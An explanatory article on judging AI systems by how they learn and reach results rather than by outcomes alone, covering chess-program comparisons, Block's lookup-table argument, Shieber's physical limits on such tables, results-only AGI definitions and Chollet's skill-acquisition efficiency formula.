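# Process-based evaluation of general intelligence: judging how an AI system learns and works, not only whether it succeeds

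## What does it mean to judge a system by how it reaches its results?

Process-based evaluation examines how an AI system learned a skill or reached a result, as well as whether the result was right. The more common practice, outcome evaluation, scores a system only on whether, or how well, it completes a task. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail*, a report on a workshop about AI tests, compares current AI tests with those used in psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures hidden qualities such as reasoning. A psychometric test is meant to distinguish a student who understands the mathematics from one who memorised the answers, whereas current AI tests check only for right answers.

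Interest in process comes largely from the debate over general intelligence, which is roughly the ability to handle many kinds of task, including ones the system wasn't prepared for. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, the research page of a nonprofit that builds tests of this ability, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. A score on a skill the system already has is weak evidence of that efficiency. Researchers disagree about whether a system's method should count at all when its result is right.

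### Three chess players

Suppose three chess programs win equally often against the same opponents. The first, the relay, sends each position to an engine, a strong ready-made chess program, and plays the move it returns. The second, the record-trained player, is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, and it learned from millions of recorded games. The third, the self-taught player, received only the rules and practised against itself.

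Something close to this has happened. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on ten million human games from the website Lichess and entered it in a tournament of chess programs, where it earned an Elo rating of 2299. In the same tournament, a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns through self-play, earned 2292 when it chose its moves without looking ahead. The seven-point gap is well inside the margin of error and predicts a score of only about 51 per cent for the higher-rated network in games between the two. Stockfish, the engine a relay would probably call, rated 2711 with a twentieth of a second for each legal move, so a relay would need a handicapped engine to match the other two.

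Ruoss and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between such different programs. Leela's network, for instance, received the history of the game, while theirs received little more than the current position. Although the two tied in the tournament, the record-trained network found the complete solution to 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 88.6 per cent for Leela's network. The puzzles also tested only outcomes, so finding this difference did not require examining how either network worked.

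A tester can infer from the win rate that all three players will probably keep winning about as often against similar opponents under similar conditions. That may be enough for someone who wants a practice opponent. Beyond that, the inferences differ from player to player.

The relay only copies the engine's moves, so its win rate measures the engine's skill. If the tester cuts the connection to the engine, the relay has no move to play.

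The record-trained player holds its skill in its own network, and memorised games cannot explain that skill, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that no earlier game contained. Only 1.33 per cent of the starting positions in the puzzle set had appeared in the training data. But the win rate doesn't show how much help the network had. Ruoss and colleagues trained it on positions from game records after Stockfish had scored every legal move in each one. There were 15.3 billion scores in all, which would take the engine about 8,864 days to produce one after another. The network learned to predict those scores, so it learned from the same engine that a relay would consult. On Lichess, the program even acted as a relay for some moves. The network tended to drift from one plan to another in positions that it was winning easily, so the researchers added a patch. When its five best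 moves all looked more than 99 per cent certain to win, the program checked with Stockfish and played Stockfish's choice among them.

A self-taught player's win rate reflects a skill that the program developed through its own practice. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known case, AlphaZero, which started from random play with no chess knowledge beyond the rules. However, AlphaZero practised on an enormous scale, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate games, and its developers supplied a search procedure and a network design. A tester could not learn any of this from the win rate alone.

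A win rate at chess also reveals little about other tasks. Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, notes that computers reached superhuman chess in the late 1990s but took another twenty years to match people at Go, using completely different methods.

Three terms make the comparison more exact. *Skill* is how well a system performs a given task, and a win rate measures only this. *Priors* are the knowledge or machinery a system has before it starts learning the task. *Experience* is the data or practice it gets while learning. ARC Prize observes that a developer with unlimited priors or unlimited training data can "buy" skill. The relay's skill comes entirely from its priors, since the engine was there from the start. The record-trained player learned from a vast amount of experience that others had prepared for it, while the self-taught player generated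 its own.

Cognitive scientists have older terms for the same problem. Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* if they also produce those outputs by the same process. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn defined strong equivalence strictly, requiring the same step-by-step procedure and the same basic operations. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) considers this too strict for comparing a brain with a computer. It renames Pylyshyn's standard "hard equivalence" and counts two systems as strongly equivalent when they share seven features of process, including trial and revision, tolerance of uncertainty and response to feedback. The three chess players are not even weakly equivalent, since they may win equally often while choosing different moves.

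### Acquiring a skill and applying it

"Process" can refer to how a system learned or to how it works through a single case, and a system may do well on one and badly on the other. The first, acquisition, covers what the system started with, how much practice it needed and who supplied the practice. The second, application, is what the system does to get from the question to the answer.

An experiment on school arithmetic produced a system that learned in a creditable way but applied what it had learned less soundly. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used two methods to train a language model, a network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, to solve word problems. One version imitated human-written solutions to about 7,000 problems. The other saw five worked examples and then practised.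 It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, the researchers trained it on those that ended in the right number, and the cycle repeated. On new problems, the two versions gave wrong final answers at similar rates, 22.3 per cent for the imitator and 23.5 per cent for the version that practised.

The researchers then had people read the solutions whose final answers were right. At least one step was wrong in 11.4 per cent of the imitator's solutions and in 19.8 per cent of those from the version that practised. The size of the gap is uncertain because the readers often disagreed. The second figure falls to 7.9 per cent if both readers had to spot the mistake and rises to 31.7 per cent if one was enough. A higher rate for the version that practised still makes sense, because selecting solutions by their final answer keeps any that reach the right number despite a mistake, and the model then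 learns from the mistake. This version looks better on acquisition, since it reached almost the same skill with five worked examples instead of thousands, but worse on application.

The version of Stockfish that Silver and colleagues described in 2017 had the opposite profile. It chose moves by a sound method that people could inspect. It looked ahead through the possible replies, scored the positions at the end of each line and picked the move that led to the best position it could force. It had discovered almost none of this itself. Chess experts had chosen the features it scored, such as pawn structure and king safety, and programmers had set the weight of each feature through a mixture of hand and automatic tuning. (Later versions score positions with a neural network that learned from the scores of an earlier Stockfish.) A tester would rate the 2017 program highly for how it applied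 its knowledge but would find almost no acquisition of knowledge to assess.

### The systems and the tests

Most of the systems in the current debate have a language model at their core. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during *training*, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections in the network whenever the model makes mistakes. These strengths are the model's *weights*, and they ordinarily stay fixed once training ends. When a person uses the model, it applies what it learned in training. It can also pick things up during a conversation, but it keeps them only while the text is in its input, unless other software saves them. This matters for process evaluation because a model may adapt within a task and retain nothing from it afterwards.

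An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision, and a *tool* is anything outside the model that it can call, such as a web browser, a calculator or a chess engine. The software that connects the two is the *harness*, which some researchers call the scaffold. It controls what the model sees, remembers and can use. In the agent that *SIA* (2026) describes, the harness includes fixed instructions that precede every call to the model, the code that carries out the model's requests for tools, and the code that extracts a final answer from the model's output. An agent's score therefore measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent on a test named CORE-Bench, then 95 per cent after staff repaired faults in the tasks and the grading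 and moved the model to a less restrictive harness. The two scores don't show how much of the rise came from the harness and how much from the repairs.

A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks for comparing systems. Its results lose their meaning if the tasks, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data, because the model can then score well by recalling answers. This problem is called *contamination*. Organisers usually guard against it with a *private test set*, which they withhold from the public. According to *Schema* (2026), ARC Prize's benchmark of unfamiliar video games, the subject of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games that only the organisers run, and 55 private games for competitions.

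A test produces two kinds of record. The *trajectory* is the full log of what the system did, step by step, including its calls to tools. The *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. Both are distinct from the outcome. Anthropic gives the example of a travel agent program whose log ends with a message that it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. A reasoning trace also may not reflect the computation that produced the answer, and researchers call the degree to which it does its *faithfulness*.

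Process evaluation is a measurement that a tester can make on any system, whether or not its developers rewarded correct steps in training. It is easy to confuse with process supervision, a training method in which people or programs give feedback on each intermediate step of a solution. For example, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected 800,000 step labels to train a model that grades mathematical solutions.

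### Where the evidence comes from

A tester can judge a system's process from four kinds of evidence: how fast it learns something new, what it can do when the tester controls what it receives, the record of its behaviour, and the inside of its network.

How quickly a system learns is evidence of how it acquires skills. *ARC-AGI-3* sets out a method in which the tester puts a system into a game without telling it the rules or the goal, counts the actions it takes to finish each level on first exposure, and compares the count with that of people. The count includes the moves spent finding out how the game works. A similar test for the three chess players would be a variant of chess with different rules. The relay would fail at once if its engine knew only the ordinary game, and the record-trained player would have no records to learn from. Whether the self-taught player passes depends on whether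 "the system" means its training method or the finished network. The method could start afresh on the new rules, as AlphaZero's did for Go and for shogi (Japanese chess), but *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

The most direct way to expose the relay is to control what the system receives, since the tester need only disconnect the engine. This is much harder with a large language model, because the training data include a large part of the internet and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most developers neither track nor disclose whether benchmark questions are among them. If testers cannot control what a system has seen before, their remaining option is to choose tasks on which that earlier exposure should be of little use. ARC Prize restricts its puzzles to what it calls core knowledge, the basic notions that people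 have at birth or acquire very early with little teaching. It reasons that when a system arrives with specialised knowledge of a task, the score measures the developer's skill in supplying that knowledge.

Records of behaviour bear mainly on application. A log of the relay's calls would expose it within a move. More often a log needs interpretation, because the same success can come from a transferable idea, a memorised pattern, a brittle rule of thumb, a long search or a large number of guesses. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (Kim and Kim, 2026) lists these possibilities and describes two systems that both fail at first and later give the same correct answer. One works out why its proposal failed and changes the faulty part, while the other keeps producing new candidates until one succeeds. To tell them apart, Kim and Kim propose that the tester hold the amount of computation fixed,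 add evidence that contradicts one part of the system's current hypothesis, and check whether only that part changes.

Logs reveal little about how the two networks in the near-tie at 2299 and 2292 chose their moves, since neither searched through future moves. Leela's network took a position and produced a probability for each move in a single pass. The record-trained network took a position and one legal move and estimated the chance of winning. It did this for every legal move, and the program played the one with the highest estimate. A log could list these numbers, but to learn how a network arrived at them, a researcher has to examine its internal computations. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) does this with BT4, a more recent Leela network that plays at grandmaster level without any search. BT4 has fifteen layers and one input for each of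 the 64 squares, so a researcher can examine what the network has computed about a given square by a given layer. This requires access to the network's weights. Anyone can download the Leela project's networks, but many AI companies let outsiders use their models only through an online interface, which limits those testers to the other three kinds of evidence.

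## Does the method matter if the result is right?

A tester who cares only about results has no reason to spend effort reading a system's logs or examining the inside of its network. Turing (1950) made the classic case for judging by results in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He feared that trying to answer "Can machines think?" by studying how people use those words would lead to an opinion poll, so he replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to decide which is which. The machine tries to pass for the person, while the person tries to help the interrogator.

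Turing predicted that within about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that these figures are part of his prediction, and that anyone who runs the test can change them. The claim behind the test is only that passing gives observers good grounds for thinking a machine intelligent, so a machine that fails may still be intelligent. Turing worried that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would do badly on the test. He called this objection very strong, but thought it could be set aside if some machine did well. The dispute is therefore over whether passing is enough to show intelligence.

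### A machine that looks everything up

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it, a view he called "psychologism".

Block begins by improving his opponents' position. Human judges are easy to fool, so he drops the judge and supposes that someone has defined a "sensible" reply. Some intelligent people give no sensible replies because they are paralysed or playing dumb, so he defines intelligence by what a system can do. In the improved definition, intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He then describes a machine that meets this definition.

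In a one-hour test, people can type only so many sentences, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A very large, well-funded team could go through them all, keep those in which the second party replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would, and record them on tape. When the interrogator typed a sentence, A, the machine would find every recorded conversation that begins with A, pick one at random and type its second sentence, B. If the interrogator answered with C, the machine would find the conversations that begin with A, B and C, pick one and type its fourth sentence. It would continue this way until the hour was up.

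This machine can reply sensibly to anything, so it counts as intelligent under the definition. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a member of the team thought of that pun and put it on the tape. Block concludes that no capacity for behaviour, however impressive, is enough for intelligence.

Block doesn't think this reasoning credits every program's intelligence to its programmers. If engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, just as a person's intelligence is their own even if their parents did a great deal to produce it. The table is different because the team wrote the exact words it outputs.

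He compares the table with a man named Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other. Jones looks like a genius, but his play is no evidence of his intelligence. A tester could expose him by removing one of the grandmasters. Removing the team wouldn't expose the table, because the team finished its work before the conversation began.

The table fails because its processing is so elementary. Its borrowed cleverness is not the reason, since Block adds in a footnote that the table would be just as unintelligent if the tapes had come together by a cosmic accident, with no clever team behind them. The argument therefore concerns how a system applies what it holds, and has little bearing on how the system acquired it.

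The table's processing is clearly too simple to count as intelligent, but the example doesn't show how much richer the processing would have to be. Block admits that he can't say what richer processing consists of, beyond suggesting that it may involve general principles of learning and problem solving. In the same paper, he suggests that a computer which worked out a person's replies from a complete theory of that person's psychology would arguably be unintelligent too. According to *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007), Block later said that this went too far.

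### How large the table would have to be

An obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block does the calculation himself, starting from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the observable universe.

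Block replies that the machine only has to be conceivable, because his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim. He also mentions ways to shrink the table. The team could restrict the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, or store the conversations as a branching tree so that shared openings appear only once. It could also aim only for what most people would do in a long test, including getting bored and losing track of the conversation. He adds that there may be no limit to what a small space can store if matter somewhere in the universe is infinitely divisible.

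The computer scientist Stuart Shieber uses physics to answer this last suggestion. According to current theory, the smallest region that could store one bit (a single yes-or-no fact) is about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, so a cubic metre could hold 10¹⁰⁵ bits. The part of the universe that can affect any one place has a volume of at most 10⁷⁹ cubic metres. It could therefore store at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰ to be generous.

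English carries about one bit of information per letter, because a reader can partly guess each letter from those before it. There are therefore roughly 2ⁿ plausible texts of n letters, and the table needs an entry for each. With 10²⁰⁰ bits of storage, it can cover texts of up to about 670 letters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of talk at an ordinary speaking rate. This limit depends little on the physics. If the estimate of storage were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit would rise only to about 800 words, which two people can say in under five minutes.

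Shieber's later *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) lowers the limit further by allowing for the time signals need to cross the memory. A table that must fetch its answer from the far side of its memory could keep up a conversation for about 27 seconds. At a more realistic density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, a memory one mile in radius would last less than six seconds.

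A real test covers only a handful of conversations, though, and a small table might happen to contain those. Shieber closes this gap with the interactive proof, an idea from theoretical computer science in which a checker becomes convinced of something by setting random challenges. If a machine can reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, its chance of passing more than three-quarters of k randomly chosen tests is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A machine that passes more than three-quarters of a large number of random tests can therefore almost certainly handle at least half of all possible conversations, which is more than any physical table could hold.

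Shieber accepts Block's logical point that passing Turing's test does not strictly entail intelligence, since the table is conceivable. The definition of intelligence he defends limits how much a system may store, which is a condition on how it works. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had suggested a similar condition to Block, who replied that anyone who adds one has already agreed that processing matters. Block and Shieber disagree over whether a tester must look inside the machine to find out whether it meets the condition. Shieber argues that a tester can find out from outside by asking enough random questions and making some very safe assumptions about physics.

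*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a philosophical reply to Block, disputes an earlier step in his argument. It holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. One obvious behavioural difference is that the machine has nothing more to say when its hour is up. Block had considered this objection and answered that people can't keep up a conversation for five hundred years either. One can say that they would if they never died or ran out of memory, but that means talking about separate mechanisms for memory and language, which a strict behaviourist can't do.

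Shieber's result depends on the range of questions being enormous and on the tester drawing from all of it. Most AI benchmarks don't meet these conditions. A table with a thousand rows is enough to pass a benchmark with a thousand fixed, public questions. Chess players already use lookup tables called tablebases, which list the correct result for every position with seven or fewer pieces. Shieber's calculation also rules out only pure lookup. Physics doesn't exclude the hybrid Block had described, which combines a modest number of stored conversations with a set of conversational tricks. A language model may likewise recall some answers and work out others, so a tester usually has to ask how much of the score came from each.

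### One answer from three procedures

Block's machine and Aunt Bertha are weakly equivalent for an hour, since they give the same kinds of reply to the same remarks, but they are far from strongly equivalent. Three levels of description proposed by the vision scientist David Marr help show where they differ. Marr described any information-processing system in terms of what it computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical device that carries out the procedure.

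A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n can work in several ways. For 100 the answer is 5,050. One version adds the numbers one after another, which takes 99 additions. A second multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. A third looks up the answer in a stored list that covers every n up to 1,000. Within that range, all three agree at Marr's first level, so they are weakly equivalent, but they differ at the second. Someone who uses the multiplication rule with pencil and paper follows the same procedure as the second program but carries it out by different physical means. Two programs that both add the numbers in order would still fail Pylyshyn's strict standard if one ran on a machine that could add in a single operation and the other on a machine that had to count up in ones.

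A tester can tell these programs apart without reading their code. If n is 1,001, the first two return 501,501 and the third has no answer. If n is a billion, the first takes far longer than the second. A tester who chooses inputs with possible procedures in mind can learn a good deal about the procedure from the outputs.

The language model Centaur shows the same thing on a larger scale. Its developers trained it on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted what people would do in tasks outside its training better than models that researchers had designed for those tasks. Richardson and colleagues nevertheless call it "at most weakly equivalent" to human cognition. They cite tests in which small changes to the wording altered what a task meant to people but not to the model. In other tests, experimenters removed the instructions or made them misleading,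 and the model often still predicted the choices people make with the proper instructions, so it apparently wasn't using what the instructions meant. These were still tests of output, but the experimenters' suspicion about how Centaur worked led them to try inputs that the original tests had left out.

### Definitions that count only results

Many researchers who try to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities, deliberately leave out method. The best-known example is "Levels of AGI", a framework that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. It defines AGI by capabilities, not processes, so a system need not think as people do to qualify. It grades systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*,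 notes that the framework placed the leading language models of its time at the first level, "Emerging AGI".

Google DeepMind has since proposed a more detailed scheme on the same principle. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, learning and reasoning, and proposes giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper-secondary education. A system's score on a faculty is the percentage of those people it outperforms. The scheme measures what a system can accomplish but not how, so it doesn't prescribe any particular design. This is an advantage because designs change quickly and developers often don't disclose them. A test that depended on one kind of mechanism could become useless as soon as someone built another.

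*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its abilities and the level of each. The paper scores ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up from more than a century of statistical work on human ability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but nothing for storing new long-term memories, a gap that a single exam average would have hidden.

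Even so, both schemes include precautions about method, because the same right answer can mean different things depending on how the system reached it. One of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test is solving new problems without relying exclusively on learned habits, and whether a problem is new depends on what the system has seen before. Hendrycks and colleagues also prefer narrow tests to broad ones, partly because a system might complete a broad task by using one ability to make up for the lack of another. Burnell and colleagues want test questions kept private to prevent contamination.

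In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) make the most determined argument for judging by results alone. They find three assumptions in tests of machine intelligence: *generality*, that a system should do well across many tasks; *stability*, that some fixed set of tasks can stand for all the rest; and *realism*, that success comes from a real inner property called intelligence. They argue that only generality withstands scrutiny, because fixed sets of tasks go out of date and, after a century of research, neither psychologists nor neuroscientists agree on what the inner property would be.

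They define a system's generality as its average score over all the tasks in its environment, including untested ones. Because an average doesn't show where the successes fall, they also arrange tasks by difficulty and plot the system's success rate at each level. Their second measure, Γ, is the reciprocal of how widely the successes spread along that scale. Suppose that tasks lie evenly between difficulty 0 and 20. One system solves everything up to 10 and nothing above, while another solves half the tasks at every level. Both average 50 per cent, but the first has twice the Γ of the second because its successes are less spread out, which makes it easier to predict what it will solve. This distinction is useful and needs no theory of intelligence. However, Γ should be read alongside the average score, because a system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing else gets about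 32 times the Γ of the first system, although it solves only 5 per cent of the tasks.

Method also affects the difficulty scale, because Dhar and colleagues tie a task's difficulty to the resources needed to solve it, and those depend on the procedure. Adding up the first billion whole numbers takes a lot of computation for a program that adds them one at a time and very little for one that uses the formula. Much of process evaluation is also compatible with their argument against realism. A tester can doubt that an inner property called intelligence exists and still want to know whether a chess program is connected to Stockfish.

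People who agree to count only results can still disagree about whether a system is AGI. Aguilera Briones used sources from 2024 and 2025 to check one claim against several families of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held under a definition based on task performance. It did not hold under a psychometric definition like the one Hendrycks and colleagues use, although that definition also scores results, or under the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. One person did all the scoring, so the exercise is more an illustration than a measurement, but it shows that a definition's choice of tasks and pass mark can matter as much as whether it includes method.

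### Methods unlike human ones

Anyone who scores process has to decide which processes deserve credit, and human ones are the obvious standard. Using them invites a charge of bias. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe one form of this bias, in which researchers dismiss a language model's way of solving a problem as not genuine competence because it differs from the human way. Michael Dummett had earlier made a similar point about language, writing that a robot that behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker would have as much right as a person to be credited with knowing the language, whatever its mechanisms.

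Block agrees with much of this. He imagines Martians who trade with people, write for human journals and make enjoyable films. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work on quite different principles from ours. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians were never intelligent. He argues that his own view avoids this charge because it only rules out certain kinds of processing and doesn't require all intelligent beings to share one kind.

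That defence works for tests that look for a specific shortcut, such as a stored answer or a hidden engine. Tests that reward particular features of process are more open to the objection. Richardson and colleagues guard against it by looking for their seven features in bee swarms and slime moulds as well as in people. But one of the seven is trial and revision, so a system that solved hard problems at the first attempt would lose marks, and it isn't clear why it should.

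Tests that judge only results can also be biased towards people, because someone has to choose which results to measure. The ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues use come from tests written for humans. Burnell and colleagues accept that some aspects of human cognition may not matter for machines, and that machines may have processes people lack. Turing's game rewards imitating a person. He remarked that slow and inaccurate arithmetic would immediately expose a person pretending to be a computer, and a computer that didn't slow down could be exposed in the same way.

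### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics offers the clearest case for ignoring method. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program can then check that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from the axioms, whether the author was a professor, a language model or a program that tried random strings of symbols. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind, but they can do that without knowing how the proof was found.

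Judging a formal proof by its result works partly because the result includes every step, and the checker would reject a mistaken one. In the arithmetic experiment by Uesato and colleagues, the answer was only a number, so a model could reach the right one through a mistaken step. Very few tasks other than formal proof produce a result that includes its complete justification.

Checking a proof also doesn't show whether the program that submitted it can prove other theorems. Suppose a program searches a library for a stored proof and submits it. Asked to show that there are infinitely many prime numbers, it returns Euclid's argument, correctly written in Lean. The proof is valid, but we haven't learned whether the program could prove a statement that isn't in the library. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants this theorem, but someone deciding whether to rely on the program for the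 next one needs to know how it found the proof.

### What the method predicts

The main reply to the results-only side starts from that second person. How a system reached its past results is evidence about what it will do on tasks nobody has tried yet.

The program that adds up whole numbers shows why more testing doesn't always help. Suppose a tester can't see the code and thinks the program is equally likely to use the multiplication rule or the stored list. The tester tries 500 different numbers below 1,000 and gets 500 right answers. Either method would give these results, so the odds are still even, and the program has an even chance of getting 1,001 right. Another 400 tests in the same range wouldn't change the odds. Reading the code would show which method the program uses, and so would testing it on 1,001.

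A defender of results can point to that last question and argue that any difference in method that matters must show up in some result, so the tester should run the test that reveals it. That is often the best course when it is possible, and it is what the experimenters who changed Centaur's instructions did. But somebody has to suspect the list before they can know that 1,001 is worth asking. Some tests are also out of reach, because the failure is too rare to wait for or too dangerous to stage, or because the task hasn't come up yet. In those cases the tester has to predict the result, and knowledge of the method is some of the best evidence available.

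The results-only definitions depend on such predictions more than they seem to. Dhar and colleagues average over a whole environment, but nobody has run most of the tasks in it. If testers draw tasks at random from a pool, they can use statistics to estimate the system's score on the rest of that pool. Shieber's proof depends on the same condition. The sampling argument doesn't apply to tasks outside the pool, so anyone who trusts the old score there is assuming that the system's way of getting answers will still work.

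This practical claim could be false for any given measure of process, so each measure needs checking. A process score is worth having if it improves predictions beyond what ordinary test results allow. There is reason for caution, because Dhar and colleagues found that rankings on ARC Prize's puzzles differed markedly from rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. The puzzle scores also didn't reliably predict performance on several everyday language tasks. The comparison with LMArena isn't decisive, since votes reflect style as well as ability, but a test meant to reveal a general ability should predict performance outside the test.

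The stronger version of the case for process is about what intelligence is. If two systems would give the same results on every possible task, under all conditions, the practical version gives no reason to ask how they work, because there is nothing left to predict. On the stronger version, one of them might still be intelligent and the other not. Block holds this view, and his table is as close as he could come to such a case. Richardson and colleagues hold a different form of it, in which intelligence consists in trying, failing and revising, and the finished product is only a trace of that activity. Dummett takes the opposite view in discussing his robot, arguing that inner workings matter only so far as they affect what a system does or would do.

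No experiment can decide between these positions, because the example removes every difference that an experiment could detect. The stronger claim rests largely on the judgement that a machine which only looks things up isn't thinking. That judgement is widely shared, but Block warns that intuitions about imaginary minds are easy to manipulate, and he spends much of the paper trying to trace this one to the simplicity of the processing. Shieber's calculation doesn't affect the stronger claim. It bears on the practical claim, because it shows that no tester will ever meet the table in open conversation. The table itself does little to support the practical claim, because it never fails within the hour it covers. The evidence for that claim comes from more ordinary cases, such as the list that stops at 1,000.

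A tester can therefore accept the definition of AGI in "Levels of AGI" and still examine process, purely to predict results. If a system works in a strange way but has proved reliable across the whole range of tasks that matter, this tester can stop examining its process, whereas someone who thinks process is part of intelligence would still mark the system down.

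## How can the ability to learn be measured apart from skill?

A tester who wants to give credit for how a system acquired its skill needs a score that can differ between two systems with the same win rate. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), where much of the current debate starts, defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, or how much new skill a system gains relative to the priors and experience it uses. If two chess programs start with the same knowledge, and one needs ten games to reach a certain level while the other needs a thousand, the first is the more efficient learner.

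### Buying skill

A developer can raise a program's skill at a known task without improving its ability to learn. One way is to write the solution into the program, as chess experts did when they chose which features of a position the 2017 version of Stockfish should score. Another is to supply so much practice that the test contains nothing unfamiliar. In a small enough game, the program can look up every move, as it could with a tablebase in chess. In a larger game, it can copy the move from the most similar position in its records, and it will tend to play better as the records grow, even though its method of learning remains just as crude.

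Low skill, like high skill, is a poor guide to the ability to learn, because a quick learner may have only just started. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter raise a similar problem about people in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) when they ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts faster but makes mistakes that an adult would know how to avoid.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet separates the thing that learns from the thing that performs. During a training phase, the system under test produces a *skill program*, which then faces an evaluation phase. With AlphaZero, the training method would be the system and the finished chess network would be its skill program. The formula scores the system. Without most of its subscripts, it reads:

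I = average over tasks T of [ ω × θ × sum over curricula C of ( p × GD ÷ (P + E) ) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- T is a task. The average runs over the *scope*, which is the set of tasks on which the tester wants to compare systems.
- θ is the *skill threshold*, the score that counts as having learned the task, and ω is a weight for how much the tester values reaching it.
- C is a *curriculum*, one possible course of training, and p is its probability. The sum covers the curricula that bring the system up to the threshold.
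- GD is the *generalisation difficulty*, or how far the solution goes beyond what the training material shows.
- P and E are the system's priors and experience, and they include only information that bears on the task.

Chollet expresses the last three as amounts of information, using *algorithmic complexity*, also called Kolmogorov complexity. The algorithmic complexity of something is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it in a loop, whereas a long random string usually has no program much shorter than itself. Conditional complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces one thing when given another as input. A helpful input allows a shorter program, and the number of bits saved measures how much information the input held about the output.

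Chollet defines a task's solution as the shortest program that reaches the threshold. Suppose, for example, that this program is 1,000 bits long.

To find the generalisation difficulty, take the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training material and count the extra bits needed to turn it into the solution. If that takes 600 bits, the difficulty is 600 ÷ 1,000, or 0.6. A difficulty of 0 means that the simplest way of doing well in training already gives the solution, and a difficulty of 1 means that it gives no help. (Chollet's prose describes this quantity as the share of the solution that the training program explains, but the formula gives the share it leaves unexplained.)

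The priors are the fraction by which access to the untrained system shortens the description of the solution. If the description falls from 1,000 bits to 800, the priors are 0.2. A chess engine built into the system would add nothing to its priors for recognising birdsong, because the engine holds no information about that task.

The tester measures experience by adding up, over each step of training, the useful information in the new data that the system doesn't already hold. Irrelevant data and repetitions of what the system knows add nothing. If the total is 300 bits, the experience is 0.3.

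With one task, one curriculum and every weight set to 1, this learner scores 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.2. A second learner that reaches the same skill on the same task with priors of 0.5 and experience of 0.7 scores 0.6 ÷ (0.5 + 0.7) = 0.5, although both would get equal marks on an outcome test.

The second learner's priors and experience add up to more than the whole solution. This can happen when a learner doesn't retain what it sees, because the same information counts again each time it appears in the data. The example also simplifies Chollet's full formula, which measures difficulty relative to what the system already had at the start, so difficulty can't exceed one minus the priors. For the second learner that limit is 0.5, which would lower its score to at most 0.42.

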